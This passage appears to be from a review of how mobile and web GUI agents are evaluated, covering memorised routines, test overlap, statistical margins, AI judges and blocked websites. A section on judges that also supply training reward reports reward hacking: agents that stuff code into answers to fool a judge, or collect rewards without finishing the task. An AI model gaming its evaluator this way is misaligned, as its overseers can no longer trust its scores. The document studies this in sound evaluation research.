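GPT-4o improved even more from the structure alone, from 17.7% to 79.8% without training, probably because it could plan these tasks but could not tap accurately. On ScreenSpot-v2, a test of locating elements in screenshots, it found only about a quarter of the elements on phone screens. Hi-Agent's structure assigns planning and tapping to separate models, so the planner only has to describe what to tap.

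GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro got their low scores in the 2024 table with two particular programs for controlling the phone, and this result suggests that better programs could have raised those scores considerably. Bai and colleagues' results show that a small model with live practice can beat a much larger model with a poor connection to the screen, but they are weaker evidence that large models need live practice.

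The larger agent that produced the training examples used a 72-billion-parameter planner and a 7-billion-parameter action model. Wu and colleagues tested it on 96 tasks, again without training it on them, and it completed 93.2%. The General tasks therefore leave little room to distinguish between strong agents.

### Why General can reward a memorised routine

According to Wu and colleagues, more than 70% of both the training and the test tasks in General are searches, such as "search the weather in Paris". An agent that opens Chrome, types the query and presses Enter could therefore score about 70% without learning to do anything else. DigiRL scored 71.9%, so its score alone doesn't show whether it learned more than this routine.

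The fixed home screen at the start makes the routine even easier, because Chrome is always in the same place and an agent can learn to tap that position without recognising the icon. The recordings did not have this weakness because their starting screens were random.

Wu and colleagues tested this by giving the agents the same instructions but starting them in the all-apps view, which lists every app on the phone and has the icons in different positions.

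| Agent | Home screen | All-apps screen | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | 71.9 | 27.6 | −44.3 |
| Hi-Agent | 87.9 | 83.2 | −4.7 |

On the restaurant question about Las Vegas, DigiRL opened Contacts instead of Chrome and then kept repeating wrong actions. It failed both to find the right icon and to recover from the mistake, although pressing Home would have returned it to the familiar screen.

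Part of DigiRL's drop from 71.9% to 27.6% could come from changes since 2024, because the first figure seems to be the copied 2024 score while the second is a new result. But DigiRL scored 62.7% and 67.7% on General in the two 2025 papers that used similar conditions. Even from the lower of those scores, the drop would be 35 points, so the change of screen is very likely the main cause.

Hi-Agent's much smaller loss is good evidence that it finds icons by looking at the screen. The evidence is weaker for Wu and colleagues' claim that the two-level structure is responsible, because Hi-Agent is also built from a newer and larger model than DigiRL, and that model may be better at recognising icons. Testing a single-level agent built from the same model would help separate the two explanations.

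Agents with quite different abilities can therefore score high on General. Reporting searches separately from other tasks and varying the starting screen would reveal much of the difference and take little extra work.

### Instructions that appear in both training and test

Some test instructions also appear among the training instructions. Wu and colleagues trained Hi-Agent on 96 instructions from each subset and found that six of the General instructions (6.25%) and five of the Web Shopping instructions (5.21%) overlapped with the test. They collected new demonstrations instead of reusing the recordings, but an agent can still benefit from having practised the same instruction.

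This overlap is too small to explain Hi-Agent's scores. Even if the agent completed all the repeated tasks only because it had seen them before, removing them would lower its success rate from 87.9% to 87.1% on General and from 68.8% to 67.0% on Web Shopping.

The overlap could be larger for agents trained on the full lists. DigiRL had 438 shopping instructions for training, over four times as many as Hi-Agent. If Hi-Agent's instructions are typical of that list, about 23 of the 96 test instructions would also appear in it. This estimate is rough, but it shows that the 5% figure applies to Hi-Agent's training set, not to the whole benchmark.

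Training and test tasks also share shopping templates, which a count of identical instructions doesn't detect. These shared templates limit the benchmark as a test of whether agents can handle unfamiliar tasks more than the few exact repeats do.

### How precise a score from 96 tasks can be

DigiRL's 71.9% on General corresponds to 69 of 96 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of the tasks one cares about, the standard error is

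√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.719 × 0.281/96) ≈ 0.046

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about nine points, in each direction, from roughly 63% to 81%. For DigiRL's 67.2% on Web Shopping, the interval is roughly 58% to 77%.

Bai and colleagues report a much smaller uncertainty for the General score, 71.9 ± 1.1. The ±1.1 is the spread between two repetitions of the experiment, which fits scores of 68 and 70 completed tasks. It measures how much the result changed when they trained and tested again on the same tasks, not how much it would change with 96 different tasks.

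The distinction is easiest to see with some notation. Let qᵢ be the agent's probability of completing task i, n the number of tasks and R the number of runs of the same trained agent. If the runs are independent, the variance of the average score is

Var(q)/n + mean of q(1 − q)/(nR)

The left-hand term comes from some tasks being easier for the agent than others, and the right-hand term comes from luck within each attempt. More runs reduce only the right-hand term. An agent that always completes the same 72% of tasks and always fails the rest would get the same score in every run, so the reported spread would be zero, but its standard error for a new set of 96 tasks would still be 4.6 points.

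DigiRL scored 63.5 ± 0.0% on the General training tasks, meaning that the repetitions gave the same result, and 71.9% on the 96 test tasks from the same subset. An agent would normally do better on tasks it had practised, so the difference probably reflects which tasks happened to be in each list. Gemini 1.5 Pro with numbered elements did better on the training tasks, completing 31 of them and 16 of the test tasks, although it had practised neither. Which list is easier therefore seems to depend on the agent, as it does for the subsets.

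Two repetitions are also too few to measure the spread between runs reliably. Feng and colleagues trained DigiRL three times and found a spread of 5.3 points on General and 6.1 on Web Shopping, several times the spread Bai and colleagues reported. This variation adds to the sampling error.

Hi-Agent's 16-point lead over DigiRL on General is very probably real, since the margin of error from the choice of tasks is about 11 points. Its 1.6-point lead on Web Shopping is no evidence of an advantage, since the margin there is about 13 points. GPT-4o with the two-level structure scored about eight points higher than DigiRL on General, which is also within the margin of error.

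These margins treat the two agents' tasks as separate samples, but both agents attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task could give a more precise answer. For example, if one agent completed every task that the other did and eight more, a lead of eight points would be convincing. This comparison is only possible if papers publish the result for each task as well as the success rate.

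The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample, but Bai and colleagues took the first 96 in the list. If similar instructions are next to each other, those 96 provide less information than 96 random ones, and the true margin is wider. A margin of three points for an agent that completes 72% of tasks would require about 860 independent tasks, but General has only 545 distinct instructions, most of them searches.

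## Judging success from screenshots with a vision-language model

The margins of error in the previous section do not account for incorrect verdicts. In the live General and Web Shopping tests, a judge model gives the verdicts, and it makes mistakes.

There are few other ways to judge open-ended tasks on live sites. A question like "What's a good restaurant in Las Vegas?" has too many acceptable answers to compare against a recording, and researchers can't inspect an online shop's data to check whether a task succeeded. People can review screenshots for one test of 96 tasks, but this is less practical for DigiRL, which also needed a verdict on every training attempt.

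### Two ways to build a judge

*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which shares four authors with DigiRL, had already compared two designs for judge models on tasks from Android in the Wild. In the end-to-end design, a vision-language model receives the instruction, the agent's actions and a screenshot, and is asked to reason in writing before answering "success" or "failure". In the other design, a captioning model turns the screenshot into text, and a language model then judges the attempt from that text, the instruction and the actions.

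A caption can leave out a detail needed to judge whether the task succeeded, such as a price. To reduce such omissions, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight captioning model on 1,263 screenshots with detailed descriptions, which GPT-4V drafted and people corrected. They did not show this model the instruction, because when they did, it tended to describe things that the task called for but that were not on the screen. Both designs used only the last screenshot of an episode, because adding earlier ones had not helped in preliminary tests.

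For the phone test, the researchers drew 120 instructions, 40 each from General, Web Shopping and GoogleApps. They ran CogAgent and two sizes of Auto-UI on an emulator, added the human recordings of the same tasks, and had people judge whether each episode succeeded. They also tested the model judges on WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites, where hand-written code determined success. The table shows the percentage of episodes on which each model judge agreed with the human or code verdict.

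| Judge | Phone tasks | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, end-to-end | 90.6 | 80.6 |
| Qwen-VL-chat, end-to-end | 70.2 | 68.0 |
| Captions, then Mixtral | 92.9 | 74.4 |
| Captions, then GPT-4 | 89.8 | 82.1 |

The phone figures cover about 480 episodes, so the differences among the three best judges could be due to chance. Many of these episodes were also easy to judge. The larger Auto-UI completed almost none of the tasks, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have been right about nearly all of its episodes.

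The judges ranked the three agents and the human recordings in the same order as people did. Action matching reversed one of the six pairs, ranking the larger Auto-UI above the smaller one. This is good evidence against ranking agents by action matching, but four sets of episodes are too few to show that a judge can distinguish agents that perform similarly.

People judged about 36% of the human recordings to be failures because the person recording had stopped too early, done the wrong task or got a detail wrong. Annotators for Android in the Zoo rejected a somewhat smaller share of episodes, 28%.

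Pan and colleagues examined a sample of the judges' errors on WebArena. About half of the errors by judges that used GPT-4V or GPT-4 came from faulty reasoning, and 30% came from ambiguous tasks or success criteria. Misread screenshots and details missing from captions were much less common causes. The judge's stated reasoning was wrong in about 10% of the correct verdicts.

### A verdict on every screen

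Bai and colleagues changed this procedure for DigiRL. Their judge evaluates every screen of an episode instead of only the last one:

1. After each action, a program sends Gemini 1.5 Pro the instruction and the new screenshot.
2. The prompt includes worked examples, which show the model how to get from a screenshot and a task to a verdict.
3. If the model answers "success", the episode ends and counts as completed.
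4. If it answers "failure", the agent continues until it reaches the step limit.

This rule gives an agent credit for reaching the right screen, whether or not it recognises that it has finished. The small model that Li and colleagues trained on AndroidControl was weak at recognising the end of a task. That weakness would not lower an agent's score under DigiRL's rule, but it could matter a lot to a user, because an agent that reaches the headset's page and keeps tapping might close the page or put the headset in the cart.

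Ending the episode at the first "success" also hides what the agent would have done next. For the General instruction "Set an alarm for 6pm", the judge might accept a screen on which the agent has selected 6pm but not yet saved the alarm. The episode would then end without showing whether the agent would have saved it.

Each additional screen also gives the judge another chance to record a false success, so a low error rate per screen can still produce a high error rate per episode. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1% of the screens that don't complete the task, independently of one another. An agent that fails a shopping task after 20 steps would then have a 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% chance of being counted as successful. The true figure is probably lower for an agent that gets stuck, since the judge will tend to give the same verdict on the same screen.

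### What an average error of 2.8% can hide

Bai and colleagues compared their judge with people and reported an average error of 2.8%. This is the difference between the success rates from the judge and from people, not the share of episodes on which the judge and people disagreed.

A judge can get the overall success rate right while misjudging individual episodes, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If 60 of 100 episodes succeeded, and the judge marks eight successes as failures and eight failures as successes, its success rate is still 60%.

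| | Judge answers "success" | Judge answers "failure" |
|---|---|---|
| 60 real successes | 52 | 8 |
| 40 real failures | 8 | 32 |

The judge reports 60 successes, which is exactly right, although 16 of its verdicts are wrong. The eight failures it accepted are false positives, and the eight successes it rejected are false negatives. Two measures separate these errors:

- Precision is the share of the judge's "success" verdicts that are correct, here 52/60 ≈ 87%.
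- Recall is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, also 52/60 ≈ 87%. The two are equal only because the numbers of false positives and false negatives are.

Exact cancellation depends on how often the agent succeeds. Let s be the true success rate, r the judge's recall and f the share of real failures that it accepts. Then

reported success rate = s · r + (1 − s) · f

In the example, r is 0.87 and f is 8/40 = 0.2. For an agent that completed only 15% of its tasks, the same judge would give a success rate of 0.15 × 0.87 + 0.85 × 0.2 ≈ 30%, twice the true rate.

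This makes the 2.8% better evidence than the first example suggests. It is an average over agents whose success rates range from around 15% for Auto-UI to around 70% for DigiRL. A judge with the error rates in the example would have greatly overestimated the success of the weaker agents. DigiRL's judge was therefore probably more accurate than that, unless its error rates happened to vary between agents in a way that kept the totals close. Still, the 2.8% doesn't give the judge's precision or recall, and an average can hide a larger gap for one agent.

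### Comparing verdicts one at a time

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on individual episodes. Experts labelled 1,302 web-agent episodes from five benchmarks for success, side effects and needless repetition. Twelve judges, built from three designs and four language models, evaluated the same episodes. None reached 70% precision, meaning the experts disagreed with more than 30% of each judge's "success" verdicts.

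The experts' labels contain errors too. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert reviewed 30 of the episodes that AgentRewardBench labels as successes and judged eight of them to be failures. In one, the agent was asked to open the item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a mobile screenshot. Because the sample was small, the true share of wrong "success" labels could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%, and the reviewer may have been stricter than the original experts. But such errors make lenient judges look better than they are and penalise judges that correctly mark these episodes as failures. Careful labelling takes a lot of time. *OSReward* (2026), a newer test of judges on several platforms, took about 800 hours of human work.

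Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for phones in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. They collected 931 episodes by four agents in 68 apps, using tasks from six benchmarks. Two to four people labelled each episode and discussed any disagreements. Before discussion, pairs of labellers agreed 88.4% of the time, which shows that some episodes are hard for people to judge too.

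The researchers combined six judge designs with five models, and the resulting 30 judges were between 76.4% and 90.9% accurate. The table shows four of them. The last column gives the success rate each would report for these episodes, calculated from its precision and recall. According to the human labels, the true rate was 53%.

| Design | Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
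|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 48 screenshots and the actions | Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9 | 87.6 | 96.3 | 58 |
| All screenshots, with taps marked | GPT-5-mini | 90.6 | 87.8 | 95.5 | 57 |
| All screenshots, with taps marked | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.1 | 73.3 | 98.2 | 71 |
| Last screenshot and element tree | GPT-5-mini | 76.4 | 90.5 | 61.9 | 36 |

The last two judges have similar accuracy, but one would give almost twice the success rate of the other. Changing the judge can therefore shift a paper's headline result by tens of points, even if the agent stays the same.

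Rankings are less sensitive to judging errors. Wang and colleagues ranked 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, and the ranking from the most accurate judge had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from human labels. However, true success rates ranged from 14% to 89%, so many pairs were easy to order. With weaker judges, some combinations moved by up to 13 places.

Different models also make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined episodes that at least four of five judge designs got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such episodes were false negatives. Most often, the judges relied too much on the last screenshot when the agent had completed the task earlier. In other cases, they failed to recognise an unfamiliar sign of success, or no screenshot showed the relevant change.

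Of the 78 such episodes with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 were false positives. The judges often missed a condition in the instruction, such as "nearest" in a request for a parking lot, or counted a partly completed task as a success. Both models also accepted screens that only resembled the correct one, which in the headset task could be the page of a different Razer product.

A judge can reach the wrong verdict when a screenshot doesn't show the result of an action. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a desktop benchmark, the judge accepted some actions that seemed to work while another window hid the actual result. It also rejected some successes because the agent had minimised the relevant window before the screenshot.

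Scoring scripts can instead reject valid successes. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a human audit of the scripts that score the desktop benchmark OSWorld-Verified. The audit found no false positives, but the scripts had rejected about 35 valid successes by one agent. In one task, the script rejected the agent for changing a browser's language with typed commands instead of through the menus.

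More elaborate judges are not necessarily better. The design in the first row of the table gives the model only the instruction, the actions and a sample of screenshots, and it worked best with three of the five models. Adding the element trees to the screenshots made little difference. Image quality mattered more, since 16 screenshots at a higher resolution led to better verdicts than 192 at a very low one.

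A separate step for extracting evidence can help when the verdict depends on small details. *EVIDENT* (2026) evaluates whether agents base their answers on what was on the screen. Its judge agreed with people 89–97% of the time when given extracted evidence, but only 58–72% when given the raw screenshots. Extraction may have helped so much more than elaborate designs did in the phone test because these verdicts require more than deciding whether the task succeeded.

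A judge also needs testing on episodes that its developers didn't use to tune its prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge for a task involving code repositories rather than screens. After its developers tuned the prompt on a small subset, the judge matched human labels 80% of the time on that subset but only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

### GRADE: written criteria for the whole episode

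Many judge errors come from overlooked conditions, so one remedy is to write the conditions down for each task. Sui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidDaily*, did this for 350 tasks in 94 widely used commercial apps, whose internal data researchers can't read. Agents operate real phones, with at most 60 steps and 40 minutes per task. (The *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) used an earlier version with 235 tasks, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.)

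Each task has three kinds of criteria. The first lists what the agent must do, including the right product or place and any conditions. The second describes a good result if the agent has to write or create something. The third lists what the agent must not do, such as completing a payment when the user only asked to see the price.

The judge, called GRADE, applies these criteria in two stages. It first goes through the episode step by step and records evidence, such as facts it has confirmed, options the agent has compared and obstacles the agent has met. This keeps details that appeared on only one screen midway through, such as a price. It then compares the evidence with each kind of criterion and combines the results. Fixed rules settle conflicts between them. For example, an unresolved obstacle can make the episode a failure even if everything else seems fine.

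Sui and colleagues compared GRADE with labels for 879 episodes that people had reviewed in three rounds. It agreed with 87.37% of them.

| | GRADE answers "success" | GRADE answers "failure" |
|---|---|---|
| 213 real successes | 188 | 25 |
| 666 real failures | 86 | 580 |

The headline figure is less impressive than it sounds because a judge that always answered "failure" would have agreed with people on 76% of the episodes. GRADE's recall is 88%, but its precision is 69%, so almost a third of the episodes it labelled successful were failures. Its labels gave a success rate of 31%, when the true rate was 24%.

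Most of GRADE's accuracy comes from the first stage, since a version without the second agreed with people 84.76% of the time. The second stage mainly reduced false positives, from 106 to 86. The choice of model mattered much more. Replacing Gemini 3 Pro, which the main version uses, with GPT-4o lowered agreement to 65.64% and raised false positives to 279. GPT-4o reported success for more than half of the episodes. *UItron* and *VEM* also used GPT-4o to judge their live tests. Their tasks and prompts were different, so the same error rates may not apply, but GPT-4o's errors here are a reason to be cautious about the success rates they report.

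The experiment does not show clearly how much the written criteria help the judge. On 100 especially difficult episodes, five people without expert training agreed with the reference labels 49–60% of the time without the criteria and 56–67% of the time with them. GRADE's agreement rose only from 72% to 73%. On these episodes, the criteria helped people more than they helped the model, perhaps because the model's main problem was failing to notice details in the screenshots.

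Gemini 3 Flash did best of the 12 agents in the main test, completing 62.0% of the tasks according to GRADE. Gemini 3 Pro came second with 58.6%, and the best agent trained specifically for operating screens scored 42.3%. If GRADE's average error rates applied to Gemini 3 Flash, its true success rate would be about 65%, because at that level GRADE would mark slightly more successes as failures than failures as successes.

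The average error rates can't apply to every agent, though. GRADE accepted 13% of the real failures in the audit. At that rate, an agent that failed every task would score about 13%, but the weakest agent scored only 9.7%. GRADE presumably makes fewer errors on very weak agents because their failures are more obvious. Its errors may also favour particular agents. The two highest-scoring agents come from the same family of models as the judge, and Sui and colleagues do not report the per-agent error rates that would show whether this affected the ranking.

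### When the judge also supplies the training reward

DigiRL used the same judge to reward the agent's practice attempts and to score the finished agent. A false positive in training is worse than one in testing, which only distorts the score, because it trains the agent to repeat something that didn't work. The judge will probably accept the same wrong behaviour again when it scores the finished agent, so the mistake also raises the score.

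False positives are most harmful at the start of training, when the agent rarely succeeds. With the error rates from the 100-episode example, an agent that completes 15 of 100 attempts would be rewarded for about 13 successes and 17 failures, so more than half of the rewarded attempts would be failures.

An imperfect judge can still help improve an agent. Pan and colleagues trained the smaller Auto-UI on General tasks, using a judge to select the steps that seemed to help. The agent went from completing 15 of 96 test tasks to 26, whereas training on its attempts without selection gave about 19. False negatives can do more damage when a judge decides whether an agent should try again, because they make the agent repeat a task it has already completed. In the same paper's preliminary tests on WebArena, the repeat attempt almost always failed.

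Wang and colleagues measured how much a judge's errors harm training. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter agent four times on easy AndroidWorld tasks, once with rewards from the benchmark's own code and three times with rewards from judge models. They then used the benchmark's code to score all four agents. The table shows each reward's agreement with people and the agent's best success rate during training, in percent.

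| Source of the reward | Agreement with people | Easy tasks | All 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 94.6 | 54.6 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2 | 45.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8 | 42.6 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8 | 39.9 | 26.4 |

The agent trained with code-based scoring had an advantage because the same code scored the test. Comparing the three judges with one another is fairer, and in that comparison the more accurate judge produced the better agent. GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 had much higher precision (93.7% against 80.2%), and its agent did slightly better. This is consistent with false positives being especially harmful in training, but the evidence is weak because the two agents were tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

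The clearest cases of agents learning to exploit a judge come from outside phone control. In experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work in simulated apps, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers, which led the judge model to accept them wrongly. The researchers had to add a check on the style of the answers. In a robot assembly task described in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent collected high rewards from a vision-language model without ever completing the task. In a milder case from the paper on code repositories, an agent's score rose because its wording moved closer to the wording the judge rewarded, while its precision in finding defects stayed the same.

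*MobileGym* (2026) includes a small test of whether training makes a phone agent harder to judge. People checked a judge's verdicts on 118 episodes on real phones and found 10.2% of them wrong. The error rate was 11.9% for the trained agent and 8.5% for the same model before training. If the episodes were split evenly, those rates amount to seven errors and five, far too few to establish a difference. The judge made no errors on another 30 episodes in which both versions failed in obvious ways, which supports the explanation for GRADE's low error rate on weak agents.

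Using one judge for both training and evaluation is common. *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator* trains web agents on real sites with a judge's verdict as the reward, and *CUA-Universe* (2026), which covers desktop applications, uses the same judge to select training data and to produce its main score. The risk seems small in *CUA-Universe*. Three people who did not know the judge's verdicts reviewed 480 episodes it had accepted and found 475 complete successes and five partial ones. Of 480 episodes it had rejected, 25 were successes. But a check like this supports later scores only if the judge remains as accurate on agents trained with its verdicts.

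One way to reduce false positives is to run the judge several times and count an episode as a success only if every result is "success". *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes ZeroGUI, a system that does this. If the results were independent, three runs would reduce the example judge's false positives from 20% of failures to less than 1%, but would lower its recall from 87% to 65%. In practice, the benefit will be smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

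Another safeguard is to score the finished agent with a judge that played no part in its training. The second judge may share some of the first one's weaknesses, though not all. In the phone test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B tended to make opposite kinds of error, yet 17 failed episodes were judged successful by most of the designs with either model.

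## Websites that change or block the agent

An agent can complete the headset task only if newegg.com loads, doesn't block it and has a working search field. By 2025 the site often blocked agents. The same agent can therefore score differently on the same instructions, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

### What varies apart from the agent

Sites and apps change their layouts, which hurts an agent that has learned where the buttons were. A pop-up advertisement usually delays an agent by only a step or two, but a login request can stop it if it has no account. The order of search results changes, so "select the first entry" can mean a different product each day.

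Other problems leave the agent with little or nothing it can do. A page may load only in part, or the site may show a captcha, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Some sites block automated visitors completely. Testing can itself cause a block. The failures analyzed by Bai and colleagues include cases where a site temporarily blocked DigiRL or another agent because of frequent visits. Their system could run up to 64 emulators at once.

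The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo, describes an agent trained on hundreds of real phones. It lists account states, unstable networks and the many versions of large apps among the conditions that simulated environments fail to reproduce.

### An agent that stopped learning

Bai and colleagues ran a small test of how quickly an agent goes out of date. They trained DigiRL on attempts from 1 to 3 June 2024, then used shopping tasks to compare a frozen version with one that kept learning from new attempts between 7 and 11 June. The frozen version gradually got worse, but the updated one did not.

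The gap between the two versions overstates the effect of ageing, because the updated agent had more training and might have improved even on unchanged websites. The frozen agent's decline is better evidence, since that agent did not change. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in websites and apps. Temporary blocks caused by the experiment's own traffic could also have contributed. So could chance, since the test followed one agent for only a few days. The experiment shows that live scores may shift within about a week, but it is too small to establish how fast agents usually age.

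The reported uncertainty in DigiRL's main results is the spread between two repetitions of each live training run. The repetitions started at least two days apart, so the spread includes some variation in the websites, but it can't include changes that happen over months.

### The same tasks in 2025

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) returned to the General and Web Shopping tasks with Digi-Q, an agent that learns only from stored attempts. A value model estimates how likely each possible action on a stored screen is to lead to success. Auto-UI proposes 16 actions for each screen, and Digi-Q learns to imitate the one with the highest estimate if that action is better than what the agent would do on average.

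Two of the five shops caused failures that the researchers had not seen in 2024. Newegg was very likely to block the agent, and Costco's site did not accept the Enter key, which agents use to submit a search. The researchers say these problems are the main reason some of their shopping scores are lower than the original ones. The table compares the two papers' success rates on the test tasks, in percent.

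| Agent | Web Shopping, 2024 | Web Shopping, 2025 | General, 2024 | General, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, numbered elements | 8.3 | 8.3 (copied) | 13.5 | 13.5 (copied) |
| CogAgent | 38.5 | 38.5 (copied) | 25.0 | 25.0 (copied) |
| Auto-UI | 17.7 | 25.0 | 14.6 | 22.9 |
| Filtered BC, stored attempts only | 45.8 | 43.8 | 50.7 | 54.5 |
| DigiRL, stored attempts only | 45.8 | 47.6 | 62.8 | 59.0 |
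| DigiRL, with live practice | 67.2 | 57.3 | 71.9 | 74.5 |
| Digi-Q | – | 58.0 | – | 71.2 |

The version of DigiRL trained with live practice scored almost 10 points lower on the shopping tests than it had in 2024. Its score on the shopping tasks used for training fell further, from 68.2% to 52.6%, while its General scores did not fall. This pattern fits the explanation that the shopping sites caused the drop. Luck in training may account for part of it, since DigiRL runs on Web Shopping had a spread of about six points in the CoSo experiments.

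The agents that learned only from stored attempts show no clear drop. Bai and colleagues had collected new attempts for them, and a larger share of these succeeded than before, which probably offset some of the harm from the blocked shops.

Auto-UI's higher score is harder to explain. It completed 24 of the 96 shopping tests, up from 17, even though two of the shops had become harder to use. Chance could explain a gain of seven tasks, but Auto-UI also did better on the other three lists of tasks, and its average over all four rose from 15% to 24%. The researchers re-evaluated the agent without retraining it, so something else in the test probably changed in its favour. Possible causes include the judge model, the emulator and the settings for running the agent, but the researchers do not identify one.

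### Which comparisons survive

DigiRL's training improves on Auto-UI's Web Shopping score by 49.5 points when both scores are from 2024 and by 32.3 points when both are from 2025. Each comparison is reasonable within its own paper. Subtracting the 2024 Auto-UI score from the 2025 DigiRL score gives 39.6 points, but that figure combines the effect of training with the effect of whatever changed between the two tests.

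The most reliable comparisons are among the agents that *Digi-Q* re-measured. Digi-Q beat the version of DigiRL that also used only stored attempts by about 10 points on Web Shopping and 12 on General. It roughly matched DigiRL with live practice, at 58.0% against 57.3% on Web Shopping. These newer measurements don't support the large gap suggested by comparing Digi-Q's 58.0% with DigiRL's original 67.2%.

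The source of the newer DigiRL scores is somewhat unclear. According to an appendix, the results for DigiRL and Filtered BC are the same as in the original paper, but the table shows different numbers. The sentence appears among the training settings, so it probably means the settings stayed the same.

Bai and colleagues defend the comparison with the copied scores, which they date to March 2024. They argue that the older agents would do worse if tested again, because shops have started blocking agents, so an agent that beats the old scores would also beat those agents today. This argument works only if the test became harder for every agent, and Auto-UI's gain suggests that part of it became easier. Digi-Q's lead of about 50 points over GPT-4V on Web Shopping is almost certainly real, because it is much larger than any change in the re-measured scores. Its 19.5-point lead over CogAgent is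 probably real too, but less certain, because some re-measured scores on the training tasks changed by about 15 points.

Later papers can spread the problem by copying scores from both years into one table. For the shopping training tasks, Wu and colleagues list DigiRL's 2024 score of 68.2% alongside Digi-Q's 2025 score of 53.1%, which makes DigiRL look 15 points better. *Digi-Q* reported 52.6% for DigiRL and 53.1% for its own agent.

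### Replacing the two shops

Wu and colleagues found the same two faults when they inspected Hi-Agent's failures by hand. They replaced newegg.com and costco.com with ebay.com and reran the shopping tasks. Hi-Agent's success rate rose from 68.8% to 91.2% on the test tasks and from 70.3% to 92.7% on the training tasks.

The two faulty shops, Newegg and Costco, might not account for a gain of this size. If each of the five original shops had a fifth of the tasks and every Newegg and Costco task failed, no agent could have scored above 60%, but Hi-Agent scored 68.8% before the change.

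The three levels of task offer a partial explanation. Level 1 tasks only require the agent to open the site, so Costco's problem with the Enter key should not affect them. If the levels were also equally common, success on Costco's level 1 tasks would raise the maximum to 66.7%, which is still too low. The real increase may be smaller, because only five different level 1 instructions are possible, one for each shop, and they could make up a third of the test only if the list repeats them many times.

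Either Newegg and Costco have less than an equal share of the tasks, or some attempts at their harder tasks succeeded. Neither paper gives the number of tasks per shop. A rough estimate of the share that was impossible, b, follows from assuming that Hi-Agent completes the same proportion of all other tasks before and after the change:

68.8% = (1 − b) × 91.2%, so b ≈ 25%

If the training tasks' rate of 24% also held for the test tasks, about 24 of the 96 would have been impossible. That is plausible if the two faulty shops, out of five, accounted for a small share of the tasks or if the faults did not affect every attempt.

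The estimate also roughly fits DigiRL's lower scores. If a quarter of the tasks had become impossible, its 2024 results would have fallen to about 51% on the test tasks and 52% on the training tasks. The 2025 measurements were 57.3% and 52.6%. This supports the diagnosis, though Auto-UI's unexplained improvement means that blocked shops can't be the only change.

The 91.2% still comes from a different test, with four shops instead of five. eBay may be easier to search than Newegg or Costco were when they worked. The replacement can also create duplicate tasks, since "Go to newegg.com" and "Go to costco.com" both become "Go to ebay.com". Wu and colleagues also chose the change after seeing which tasks their own agent failed.

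Most importantly, they report the new test only for Hi-Agent. DigiRL would probably also score higher without the two faulty shops, so comparing Hi-Agent's 91.2% with DigiRL's 67.2% or 57.3% would credit the agent with an improvement in the websites. The result does show that Hi-Agent can complete most simple shopping searches when the sites work. (The figure does not correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 96, so it may be an average over several runs or come from a list of a different length.)

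### Running the agents at the same time

The most direct remedy is to rerun the older agents whenever a new one is tested, on the same days and with the same judge. Changes to the websites then affect all the agents, and the difference between them is easier to interpret. Alternating between agents task by task is best, because if one agent runs through the whole list first, its visits could cause a site to block the next one.

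Researchers cannot always rerun an older agent, even when they can afford to, because companies withdraw old models and some agents' weights are not public. If the agent was trained by practising on live websites, researchers must also decide whether to test its original weights or train it again. Testing the original weights shows how well an agent from 2024 performs on today's sites, while retraining shows how well its method works on them.

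Blocked tasks can also hide differences between agents, even when the agents are tested at the same time. If a quarter of the tasks are impossible for everyone, agents that complete 80% and 92% of the rest will score 60% and 69%. The 12-point difference shrinks to nine, and no agent can score above 75%. Researchers could avoid this by hosting their own copies of sites and apps (see the next section), but the test would then no longer measure how an agent handles the live web.

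### Scores with and without aborted tasks

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, define two success rates for a browser agent they trained on live websites. For the official rate, the agent works through a paid browser service that solves captchas and keeps sessions stable. For the other rate, the agent uses an ordinary browser, and the calculation excludes aborted tasks, which are those ended by something other than the agent, such as a blocked page or a lost connection.

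Reporting the same agent's success rate with and without aborted tasks would show how much blocking matters, but the paper by Yang and colleagues doesn't quite allow this comparison. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, the main agent's official rate is 67.0%. The rate without aborted tasks is plotted only in graphs of training progress, and is described in the text as over 50% in one experiment. The two rates were also measured with different judge models and different amounts of randomness in the agent's choices, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of the browser service. Yang and colleagues do not report how many tasks they excluded.

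They do show that access problems are common. They inspected 100 failed attempts on Online-Mind2Web, made without the paid service, and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Blocked access, captchas and pages that did not load | 51 |
| Faulty reasoning or missing knowledge | 27 |
| Clicking the wrong element or misreading the page | 13 |
| Unclear tasks or mistakes by the judge | 9 |

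These are shares of failures, not of all tasks. If an agent failed 40% of its tasks and the sample were typical, access problems would account for failures on about 20% of all its tasks. Access problems will usually make up a larger share of a better agent's failures, because it makes fewer mistakes of its own.

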